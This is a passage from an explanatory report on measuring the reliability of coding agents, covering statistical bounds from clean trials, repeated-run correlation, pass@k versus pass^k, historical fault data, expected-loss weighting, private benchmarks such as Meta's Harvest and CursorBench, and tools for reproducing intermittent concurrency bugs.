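Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is more than the number of tasks in any of these benchmarks. A large company could afford that many runs, which would cost at most $60,000 at the $2-per-task limit used in the original SWE-Bench Pro runs. Writing 30,000 different tasks with trustworthy tests would be much harder.

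The bound is only an upper limit, so an agent with a perfect score on 500 tasks may fail far less often than 0.6 percent of the time. But an agent has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, it has only a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74 percent. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need about 47,000 trials to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Claude Opus 5's four or so failures on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 give an upper bound of about 1.4 percent.

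The rule limits only the rate of failures that the tests detect. If the tests catch a share d of the bad patches, the visible failure rate is d × f, and the upper bound on f becomes 3/(d × n). Suppose some of an agent's patches contain a race condition that the tests expose in 1 percent of runs. With one test run per patch, d is 0.01, so a perfect score on 500 tasks is compatible with a race condition in up to 60 percent of the patches.

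### New tasks or more runs of old ones

Running 500 tasks 60 times each is an easy way to reach 30,000 trials, but it gives less evidence than running 30,000 different tasks, because runs of the same task tend to have the same result. For example, an agent that remembers the fix for django-11099 will probably solve it every time, so even 30,000 successes on that task would show almost nothing about how it would do on other tasks.

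A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent trials the repeated runs are worth. With T tasks, k runs of each, and a correlation of ρ between two runs of the same task,

effective trials = T × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For 500 tasks with 60 runs each:

| Correlation between runs of a task | Effective trials | Approximate upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
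| 0.1 | 4,348 | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 984 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.6% |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs would give only as much information as 1,000 independent trials. New tasks can resemble each other too. Ten tasks from one module of the bank's ledger may all depend on whether the agent understands the same lock, so they would give less information than ten independent trials.

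Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how reliably an agent solves a given task and for comparing two agents on a fixed set of tasks.

### What pass@k and pass^k measure

If an agent solves a task with probability q on each independent run, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k (at least one success in k attempts)

pass^k = q^k (k successes in k attempts)

A benchmark averages these over its tasks. Since nobody knows q, Bjarnason and colleagues count selections of recorded runs, as in the earlier example of 5 successes in 10. For m runs, x of them successful, the general formulas are:

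pass@k = 1 − C(m − x, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(x, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m.

Two agents can have the same average score and behave very differently. In this invented example, both succeed in half of all single attempts:

| Agent | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X solves half the tasks every time and the rest never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
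| Y solves every task half the time | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises choosing the measure that matches how failure counts in deployment. Pass@5 suits a company that can make five attempts and has a reliable test to pick out a good one. With such a test, Y would be far more useful than X. But an ordinary test for the bank's lost deposit passes nearly every patch, good or bad, so the bank could not tell which of Y's five patches was right and would do no better than with one attempt.

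Pass^k is closer to what a company needs when it uses the result of every run, but it measures the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, not the chance that k different changes do. It is also insensitive to rare failures when k is small. An agent that fails each task an average of once in 1,000 runs has a pass^5 of 99.5 percent, but only a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 changes without a failure.

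### How much agents varied in 2026

The strongest models still give inconsistent results on hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran each of seven models five times on 100 tasks that engineers had written for the benchmark. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Counting partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra averaged 63.7 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

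The figure of 80 includes any task that no model ever fully solved, so it reflects inability as well as inconsistency. The researchers also selected tasks that current models found difficult, so agents should be more consistent on routine work. Flaky tests probably contributed little to the variation, because the graders use no network, clock or random choices. This design makes the benchmark useful for measuring variation in the agents but poorly suited to measuring intermittent bugs in their patches.

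Other models varied less. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times for several closed models. The standard deviation of the main score was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last two were 0.001 apart in the main results, a difference too small to rank them. These deviations do not include the uncertainty from testing on only 32 applications, which more runs on the same applications would not reduce.

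Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at a task commonly diverge within the first few percent of their text, and that these small differences then lead to different solutions. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation, and it lowered the average score of DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent harness from 31.4 percent at its recommended temperature to 20.4 percent.

Small improvements take many runs to confirm. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain requires about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36, so halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

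Consistency also means little if an agent keeps failing. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests improvements to qualities such as speed, one agent using GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 for overall improvement in all five runs.

### Faults that fail once in 5,000 years

Some faults are so rare that no realistic test of one copy of a program would expose them. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces the results, with faults grouped by the average time one user would run the software before encountering a given fault.

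| Average time for one user to meet the fault | Share of faults | Share of the failures users meet |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two groups of faults that least often cause failures contain 61.6 percent of the faults and account for 2.9 percent of failures. The two groups that most often cause failures contain 1.4 percent of the faults and account for 53.7 percent of failures. The pattern was similar in all nine products.

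A fault that causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation can still matter to a company with many customers. If 10,000 customers run the software all year, it will cause about two failures a year. These will probably happen at different sites, and probably nobody will be able to reproduce either one.

Fixing rare faults can also do more harm than good. Suppose each repair has a 1 percent chance of introducing a new fault that causes a failure every five years for each user. Repairing a fault that causes one every 5,000 years then removes 0.0002 expected failures per user each year but adds 0.002, ten times as many. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites Adams for evidence that the reliability of some large systems levels off because later fixes are as likely to reduce it as to improve it. A company that lets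 agents repair every minor fault needs to know how often the repairs introduce new ones.

Testing and fixing also bring diminishing returns because frequent faults tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

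### The limits of testing alone

The failure rates required of software that controls aircraft are far too low to confirm by testing. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

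The number of trials matters more than the calendar time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the system handled only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They consider this unrealistic for aircraft controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. A coding agent is more like the slow system, since each change is one trial and many trials can run in parallel. A company could therefore test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but testing for a rate of 1 in a billion would take 3 billion tasks without a failure.

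Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by using Bayes' rule to predict future performance. If someone starts with no information about a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. The same calculation works approximately for tasks, so an agent that has completed 500 tasks without a failure has about a 1 percent chance of getting through a month of 50,000 changes without one.

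Multiplying two agents' error rates understates the risk when both tend to fail on the same changes. Suppose one agent introduces a fault in 1 percent of changes, and a reviewing agent would miss a fault in 1 percent. If their errors are independent, a fault gets through in 1 change in 10,000. But if both agents' errors all fall on the hardest 2 percent of changes, where each independently goes wrong half the time, faults get through in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 percent of changes, 50 times as many.

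Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder for everyone. To claim a very low combined failure rate for two checks, a company would have to measure how often they fail together, which takes as many trials as testing the whole system directly.

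### When evidence about design and process can help

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, this prior evidence can act like extra testing. If it is worth b clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate after n more clean trials falls from 3/n to about 3/(b + n). A company that has run only 500 clean tasks could claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 only if its prior evidence was already worth 29,500 clean tasks. Nearly all the confidence in that claim would come from the prior evidence.

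A good record with similar projects does not fill that gap. If a development method has succeeded in n projects out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini estimate its chance of succeeding in the next one as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, so the chance of failure is about 8 percent. The calculation assumes that someone measured success properly and that the new project resembles the old ones. For a coding agent, the second assumption is weaker if the model or harness is new, or if the agent has moved from public code to the bank's ledger.

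Evidence about the design of one piece of code can be much stronger than test results. The bank's lock, for example, rules out lost updates completely. Tests alone would need 1.5 million pairs of deposits without a lost update to show that the fault occurs in fewer than two pairs in a million, and even then the fault could be there.

The argument from the lock holds only if all code that updates the balance uses the lock, including a weekly batch job written years ago, and if the lock works on the bank's actual servers. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about mathematical proofs of correctness, which can contain mistakes and which apply to a description of the system that may not match the real one. A design argument also covers only the fault it addresses. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) therefore recommends making explicit claims, because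 no system is dependable in every respect. For example, the bank can check the claim that no two updates to a balance can overlap, but "the agent's code is reliable" is too broad to check.

Even a small doubt about the evidence can outweigh a very low claimed failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that such doubt is unavoidable and that engineers should treat it formally. Suppose the bank's experts are 99 percent sure that an agent fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 changes, but have no idea how often it fails if they are wrong. In the worst case, it would then fail every time, so the most cautious estimate of the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 percent. Passing a modest number of tests would lower this estimate a great deal, because it would rule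 out very high failure rates.

In a 2011 review of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and they rejected the idea that they had set a fixed one. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the correctness of the oracle and the test equipment more important. They also wrote that good practice is better evidence that a system has no faults at all than that it has any particular failure rate. However, they complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Without such records, a company cannot say how many clean trials a proof or a code review is worth.

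### Testing in proportion to use

A failure rate also depends on the mix of work. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a method for describing that mix. An operational profile is a list of the kinds of work a system does in real use, with how often each occurs. If kind i makes up a share w_i of the work and fails at the rate f_i, the overall failure rate is

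F = Σ w_i × f_i

Musa's article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* uses an example based on an AT&T call-forwarding system. Forwarding a fax made up 17 percent of the operations, so it received 85 of the 500 test cases. Musa reports that companies often already have such usage figures in business plans or in records from an earlier release. A bank could work out how often its coding agents would face each kind of task by sorting a few hundred recent tickets, although intermittent bugs may be under-reported.

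The method also tests how operations affect each other. Testers start with feature tests, which run each case separately with as little interference as possible. They then use load tests to run many cases at once, at random times and in the same proportions as in real use. Two deposits are much more likely to collide in load tests than in feature tests, which SWE-bench's marking resembles.

Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's data that testing in proportion to use raises the mean time to failure 21 times as effectively as testing every path through the code, because a small number of faults cause most failures. But mean time to failure counts every failure equally, and a company may care most about a rare, expensive kind. Musa allows for this by giving critical operations extra tests.

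### From failure rate to expected loss

In course slides from RIT that credit Musa, the acceptable failure rate depends on how much a failure costs. A failure that costs $1,000 may occur once in 1,000 hours of operation, and one that costs around $1 million only once in a million hours. Both rates give an expected loss of $1 an hour.

To compare agents in this way, let c_i be the cost of one failure on work of kind i. The expected loss per task is

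L = Σ w_i × f_i × c_i

In an example with invented numbers, tasks involving intermittent bugs make up 0.5 percent of the bank's work. An ordinary failure does 1 unit of damage, and a failure on one of these tasks does 200 units.

| | Share of work | Cost of a failure | Agent A fails | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 99.5% | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Intermittent-bug tasks | 0.5% | 200 | 20% | 5% |

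Loss for A = 0.995 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.20 × 200 ≈ 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21

Loss for B = 0.995 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.05 × 200 ≈ 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07

Agent A scores 99 percent on a benchmark of ordinary tasks, and Agent B scores 98 percent. A also fails less often overall, at 1.1 percent compared with 2.0 percent for B, but its expected loss is three times B's.

Rough cost estimates are enough for the bank to make this choice. B has the lower expected loss whenever an intermittent-bug failure costs more than about 13 times as much as an ordinary one. If it costs 200 times as much, B is the better choice as long as more than about 1 in 3,000 tasks are intermittent-bug tasks. An average can hide the risk of a single disaster, so a bank that could not survive a particular failure would need a separate limit on that failure.

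A perfect score on ordinary tasks barely limits the expected loss. Suppose a third agent passes 500 ordinary tasks and nobody tests it on intermittent bugs. Ordinary failures can then add at most about 0.006 to its loss, but it might fail every intermittent-bug task, which would add 1.0. Sixty clean results on intermittent-bug tasks would lower that 1.0 bound to 0.05. Adding the two upper bounds overstates the total somewhat, because both rates are unlikely to be that high at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining bounds from the rule of three makes the estimate more pessimistic in this way.

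Sampling tasks in proportion to the bank's work would be a slow way to get those sixty results, because even 30,000 tasks would include only about 150 with intermittent bugs. The bank would need far fewer tasks if it tested each kind of work separately and applied the weights afterwards. It would need about 75 intermittent-bug tasks per agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between A's 20 percent and B's 5 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. For the same chance of detecting the difference between 1 and 2 percent on ordinary work, it would need about 2,300 tasks per agent.

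## Benchmarks built from a company's own work

A company's own past changes are the obvious source of tasks for testing agents on each kind of work it does. Meta has built a benchmark this way, and so has Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent. Both benchmarks use private code, which narrows the gap between public and private code. They do much less to narrow the gap between repeatable and intermittent failures, because of how their tasks are selected and graded.

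### From a developer's message to a task

Meta calls its pipeline REAP and the resulting benchmark Harvest. *REAP* describes the steps:

1. Meta's logs show which accepted code changes contain code written by its AI assistant. The pipeline keeps a change only if it came from a single conversation. For Harvest, the developer must also have sent just one message, which becomes the task, word for word.
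2. A language model sorts each message into one of 17 types of work. Types that tests can't judge, such as explaining code, drop out. So do automatic messages, and any message that names the accepted change, because an agent could look the change up.
3. The pipeline "backs out" the accepted change, which means reversing it in today's code and leaving everything else alone.
4. A build service suggests tests that the change probably affects. It considers only tests that passed when last run on the main branch, and leaves out any that are disabled or known to be flaky.
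5. An AI agent reads the suggested tests and keeps those with a real connection to the changed code.
6. The pipeline runs each remaining test three times on the code without the change. The first two runs are warm-ups, since early runs often fail while the test machine is still setting up. The test counts as fail-to-pass only if the third run fails. Even then, the pipeline discards it if the log shows a temporary problem such as a timeout in the test runner.

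An agent under evaluation gets the message and the code without the change, and the tests mark its patch.

The pipeline checks relevance before it runs the tests because an earlier version ran every suggested test once and let in tests that had failed because of machine problems. Such a test passes even if the agent changes nothing. The new order also increased the number of tasks from 108 to 132. But when two of the researchers reviewed 25 tests that had passed the relevance check, they found three that were not relevant.

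### What Harvest showed

The 132 tasks were filtered from tens of thousands of accepted changes. The most common language is Hack, which Meta developed, and the median change is 39 lines long. Bug fixes are less common than new features and refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Many of the messages, like the bank engineer's note about Heron, use internal names and shorthand without explanation.

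Meta ran each of five models three times, and the models solved between 42.9 and 58.2 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a point of it, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind. With only 132 tasks, a score of 58 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points. Meta could use these results to rule out the two weaker models, but not to choose among the other three.

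A second experiment suggests that a company can reduce the disadvantage models have on its private code. In a basic harness, Claude Opus 4.6's solve rate rose by 6.4 points when it was given files in which developers had documented their conventions and build procedures. The files didn't help in a harness with about three times as many tools.

### Why Meta has to keep rebuilding it

SWE-bench can store an old version of Django in a container and run it for years, but old versions of Meta's monorepo, a single repository shared by many projects, soon stop working. Services such as code search cover only recent code. Compilers and other tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and some indexes the build system needs expire within days or weeks.

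REAP therefore runs each task in current code. As developers keep editing the same files, more of the old changes conflict with later ones, and the pipeline can no longer back them out. A fixed set of tasks would steadily shrink, so Meta periodically collects new ones. The new tasks are also less likely to be in any model's training data, but scores from two editions are comparable only on the tasks that appear in both.

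Companies with large monorepos typically keep test logs and failure traces only briefly, according to *REAP*. This is especially a problem for intermittent bugs. An agent can reproduce a repeatable bug without these records, but when a deposit is lost because of thread timing, they may be the only evidence of which thread ran first.

### What private tasks still leave out

Suppose the bank ran REAP on its own code, and one of its engineers had used an assistant to track down the lost deposits. The bug could drop out at almost every step:

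- The engineer's first message would probably ask why some balances were short. The classifier has a category for requests to investigate a problem, and treats it as something tests can't judge.
- Finding the cause would probably take more than one message, and Harvest accepts only one.
- If the engineer added the lock without a test, there would be nothing to grade with.
- If the bank already had a test of simultaneous deposits, it would have failed now and then, so the CI system may have marked it as flaky. REAP would then ignore it.
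- If the test had escaped that label, its third run on the old code would still almost certainly pass.

REAP discards failures that look like timeouts. This could exclude even a deadlock that happens on every run, because a deadlocked test hangs until the test runner stops it.

Longer conversations are a large part of real coding-agent use. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 agent sessions from software engineers using JetBrains editors, and 33 percent contained at least three user messages.

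Harvest also leaves out requests that never led to an accepted change, including those where the assistant did so badly that the developer gave up. In every task it includes, some of the assistant's code survived into the final change, so solve rates are probably higher than they would be on everything developers ask for. The Meta team acknowledges that its tasks are likely to be cleaner and better specified than ordinary requests.

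REAP is the best evidence that using private data is not enough to make a benchmark cover intermittent failures as well as it covers repeatable ones. All its tasks come from private code and real requests, but its rules remove intermittent bugs much as SWE-bench's do. This is an inference from the rules, because Meta has not published how many timing bugs the pipeline removed or kept.

### Private tasks without tests

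*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta project, built benchmarks for five groups of developers without requiring fail-to-pass tests. Instead, GPT-5.5 compared each agent's patch with the accepted one and scored it from 0 to 100. Nobody has to reproduce the failure, so the bank's missing lock could become a task.

In a trial on 142 tasks, the grader passed every accepted patch and rejected every patch that only added a comment. By contrast, a comment-only patch would nearly always pass a single run of the bank's deposit test. But the grader also passed 8 to 28 percent of patches containing only half of the changed files. The trial did not include masking patches, and one that locks each step separately might look very much like the real repair.

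Engineers also reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed a patch for lacking details that were not in the task. On two related benchmarks, up to one in six verdicts changed when the team repeated an identical run.

Benchmark Factory has a more basic weakness for a company that wants to know whether public rankings hold on its own code. It accepts a benchmark only if stronger models beat weaker ones on it, judging strength partly from public results. In one case, it rejected a set of tasks after a bottom-tier model kept beating a middle-tier one. This rule catches broken benchmarks, but it could also reject a sound one that contradicts the public ranking. The accepted benchmarks put GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.4, by 65.8 to 60.5 percent, even though the rule didn't cover either model. But GPT-5.5 was also the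 grader, so it may have favoured its own patches.

Graders can also work from a checklist. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) describes 43 tasks from companies' production code, with 750 conditions that experts had checked. The best of 11 agent configurations fully met a request only 14.0 percent of the time. In the bank example, one condition could be that nothing else can change a balance after the code reads it and before the code writes the new one.

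### CursorBench

Cursor builds CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions with its agent. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a tool traces accepted code back to the request that produced it. Cursor refreshes the tasks every two to three months.

These benchmarks pair short requests with large code changes. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median task description of 390 characters for the company's benchmark, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmarks. The median reference change is 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article, describes a task consisting of an error trace and the word "fix".

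A request this short can have several good answers, so Cursor grades them with an AI agent that can accept more than one. Strict tests often reject valid answers, and this method avoids that problem, but outsiders have to trust the grader. Users of the forum Hacker News complained that they could not find out exactly what CursorBench measures or how.

One published task resembles a production incident. An engineer reports that a scoring job ends with "failed after 3 attempts" even though the second and third attempts succeeded, and asks the agent to check the production logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The source code is correct, but a build tool mistranslates it, so an error from one attempt carries over into the next. The bug would look random to users because it appears only when an early attempt fails. A tester who built the code with the same version of the tool and forced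 the first attempt to fail should see it every time.

Cursor's rankings mostly agree with public ones. Its report gives scores for ten models on both CursorBench and SWE-bench Multilingual, and 38 of the 45 pairs come out in the same order. Scores for six of the ten are below. Cursor measured the SWE-bench Multilingual scores in its own harness.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
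| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% |
| Composer 2 (Cursor's own) | 61.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4% | 73.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% |

Seven pairs of models change order between CursorBench and the public benchmark, and in five of them a Cursor model leads on CursorBench. Composer 2, for example, beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 12.9 points on CursorBench but trails it by 0.1 on the public benchmark. Cursor trained Composer 2 in its own harness on tasks meant to resemble its users' work, so the model may be better for those users, but outsiders can't tell whether its advantage extends beyond CursorBench.

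Cursor has a commercial interest in the results because it sells access to other companies' models alongside its own, and because SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, bought it in August 2026. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that the editor now carries the Grok name. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, though AlternativeTo reports that access has continued past that date.

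The current scores do not obviously favour the new owner. On version 4.1, Cursor lists Gemini 4 Neon at 65.4 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.3 percent and Grok 4.7 at 48.6 percent, each at its best setting. Cursor lists no GPT-6 model and gives no reason on the page.

A private benchmark can still be contaminated. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the model's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. The company therefore left out the model's CursorBench score.

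### Sampling from past incidents

Harvest and CursorBench start with requests that people made to an agent. A company that wants tasks about rare failures has to start with the failures instead. The bank could collect a few years of incident reports and of changes that engineers released and then reverted.

An incident can supply two kinds of task. In a diagnosis task, the agent gets the original alert or complaint, the logs from that day and the code as it was then, and has to find the cause. In a prevention task, the agent gets the request that led to the faulty change, and the bank checks whether the agent's patch repeats the fault. If engineers reverted the change and never restored it, the bank doesn't need to remove it to set up the prevention task.

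Next, an engineer labels each incident by trigger. The bank can then test agents on each trigger separately and weight the results by frequency and cost, using the expected-loss formula.

Incident records are a biased source for those weights:

- They miss failures that nobody notices. A server crash sets off an alarm, whereas a balance that is 30 euros short may not.
- Companies tend to write full reports only for serious incidents, and teams with better monitoring record more of them.
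- An incident without a known cause is hard to turn into a graded task, so the hardest bugs drop out. The bank should still count them.
- Reports written afterwards often contain the answer, so the agent should see only what engineers knew at the start.
- Engineers sometimes revert a harmless change because it went out just before a failure, or for business reasons.
- Old incidents reflect old systems and mostly human mistakes. Agents may introduce a different mix of faults.

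The first bias can change the weights completely. In this invented example, the bank divides the number of recorded incidents by the chance that it notices one:

| Trigger | Recorded | Chance of noticing | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 60 | 95% | 63 |
| Heavy load | 30 | 75% | 40 |
| Order of threads | 5 | 10% | 50 |

Thread-order failures make up 5 percent of the records but about a third of the estimated total. The estimate is very rough. With only five records of these failures, their true number could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 117, even if the 10 percent figure is exactly right.

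The bank can estimate the chance that an error is noticed by comparing two independent sources, as biologists do to count animals. Suppose a full check of the ledger finds 40 wrong balances, customers report 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Customers reported 10 percent of the errors that the ledger check found (4 of 40). If they also reported 10 percent of all wrong balances, the total is 100. If large errors are more likely than small ones to appear on each list, the true total is higher.

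There is still little evidence that any of this helps a company choose a better agent. In August 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* found that the case for evaluating agents on one's own work rested on one benchmark built by practitioners and one anecdotal account. No published benchmark appears to sample incidents by trigger as described here.

### Who can check a private result

If the bank announces that an agent solved 90 percent of its private tasks, others have little reason to believe the figure unless someone independent has checked it.

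The bank could let an outside evaluator work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator should choose the sample, rerun the reference fixes, and look at both the tasks the filters kept and those they rejected. By the rule of three, finding no faults in 60 randomly chosen tasks would suggest that no more than about 5 percent of the set is faulty. The public would still have to trust the evaluator, whom the bank would probably be paying.

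A third party could also hold the tasks and run the tests, much as Scale AI does with the private split of SWE-Bench Pro, so that agent developers can't tune their products to the answers. But the bank's code then has to leave the bank, and each run sends some of it to the model's supplier unless the model runs on the evaluator's own machines. A contract can forbid the supplier to keep the code, but such material can still end up in training data by accident, as the Grok 4.5 case shows.

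Meta published its method, REAP, without the data. Other companies can copy the method, and readers can spot limits in its design, such as the single deciding run. But outsiders cannot check whether the 132 tasks are fair or whether the scores are correct. Epoch AI includes CursorBench on its own site but takes the results from Cursor's leaderboard, so the listing doesn't verify those scores either.

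*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot inspect the task mix of a closed benchmark like CursorBench or rule out a bias towards the vendor's own agent. Tencent instead matches the mix of work in its internal usage data without using any real requests, and publishes everything, including the tests and reference solutions. Of the 80 programming tasks, 34 come from real open-source changes. The bank could similarly publish an invented ledger with the same mix of triggers as its own incidents. Agents would not need to understand Heron, so the gap between public and private code would remain, but anyone could examine the intermittent bugs.

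### The case for public benchmarks

Much of what people know about faults in coding benchmarks comes from public ones, because outsiders could read the tasks and rerun them. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro depended on that access. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. They also accepted only 68 percent of the human-written reference patches, so METR adjusted the agents' results for how strict the maintainers were. METR did not conclude that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

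Private benchmarks probably have similar faults, but fewer people can find them. When Shahidi and colleagues had engineers review 30 of their tasks, the engineers rated six as poor. Meta could afford that review, but many companies would skip it. A faulty private benchmark can then mislead its owner for years without anyone outside noticing.

Public scores are also free, and a company can check a supplier's claims by running the same tasks itself. A small firm with a few dozen usable incidents cannot test twenty agents on them, but it can use public results to eliminate the weakest and then test the remaining two or three on its own tasks.

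## Making intermittent bugs repeatable and gradable

Benchmarks built from private work, like public ones, leave out intermittent bugs because their graders need a test that fails on demand. An evaluator can often get such a test by controlling whatever the failure depends on, such as the order in which threads run or the delay of a message. Where that is impossible, the evaluator can run the test many times and grade the results statistically.

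### Recording a failing run

A record-and-replay tool saves every unpredictable input a program receives during one run, then feeds them back so that the program repeats the run exactly. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, which began as a project to debug Mozilla's Firefox browser. rr saves the operating system's replies to the program and records exactly when execution switched between threads. An engineer who catches the lost deposit once under rr can replay it at will and step backwards from the wrong balance to the outdated read.

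Four of the five workloads in the paper took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long while rr recorded them. The fifth, a software build that normally uses several processor cores, took almost eight times as long because rr runs only one thread at a time. Recording a test of the file server Samba produced about 7 megabytes of compressed data per second. That is trivial for a short test, but a full day at that rate would produce nearly 600 gigabytes.

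Running one thread at a time can also stop a bug from appearing. *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016) describes a "chaos mode" that makes rr's scheduling more random so that such bugs reappear. *iReplayer* (2018) records less and slows programs by only 3 percent on average, but its exact replay does not cover programs that use their own synchronisation instead of standard locks. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) proposes recording only thread scheduling and the messages between threads, so that the browser engine Servo can keep running in parallel.

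A recording can help an agent diagnose a bug, but it can't be used to grade the agent's patch, because it matches the old program instruction by instruction and the patched program executes different instructions. To grade the patch, a benchmark needs a way to recreate the conditions that triggered the bug when running code its builders have never seen.

### Controlling the order of threads

A controlled scheduler decides which thread runs next, instead of leaving that to the operating system. The most thorough approach is to try every order. That is easy for the two deposits, which have six possible orders, but two threads with ten steps each have 184,756, and two with 20 steps each have about 138 billion. Tools for larger programs therefore try a random sample of orders.

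*Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) is a scheduler of this kind for Java. It places extra locks around the points where threads coordinate and opens them one at a time, which slowed a set of small programs to about a third of their normal speed. The team ran it on 2,664 existing tests from three mature projects and found 18 bugs that could make 371 of the tests fail. Developers have confirmed 16 of the bugs. One bug in Kafka, a messaging system, had been there for about four years, although existing tests could trigger it if threads ran in the right order.

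Fray skips sleep calls, so a patch cannot mask a bug just by adding a delay. But skipping sleeps also produces failures that would almost never happen in practice. If one thread sleeps for ten seconds while another sets a flag, Fray can end the sleep before the other thread has done anything. Java's rules allow this, but some developers were unwilling to fix such bugs, and a benchmark should not fail a patch because of them.

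Fray normally switches threads only where they coordinate. The bank's original code has no lock, so the evaluator would have to turn on a slower mode that can switch at every use of shared memory.

A language model can help find the order of steps that triggers a bug. In *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026), a model reads the code, guesses at a bug and writes a short list of steps that must happen in a particular order, and the scheduler enforces that order. On 52 small buggy programs, REINS found 48 bugs, all within about 100 controlled runs. The best conventional tool found 47 but needed thousands of runs for some. REINS took a median of seven minutes per bug, hundreds of times longer than the conventional tools. It also detects only visible failures such as crashes and hangs, so to catch a lost deposit the evaluator must add a check that stops the program when the balance is wrong.

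### The PCT guarantee

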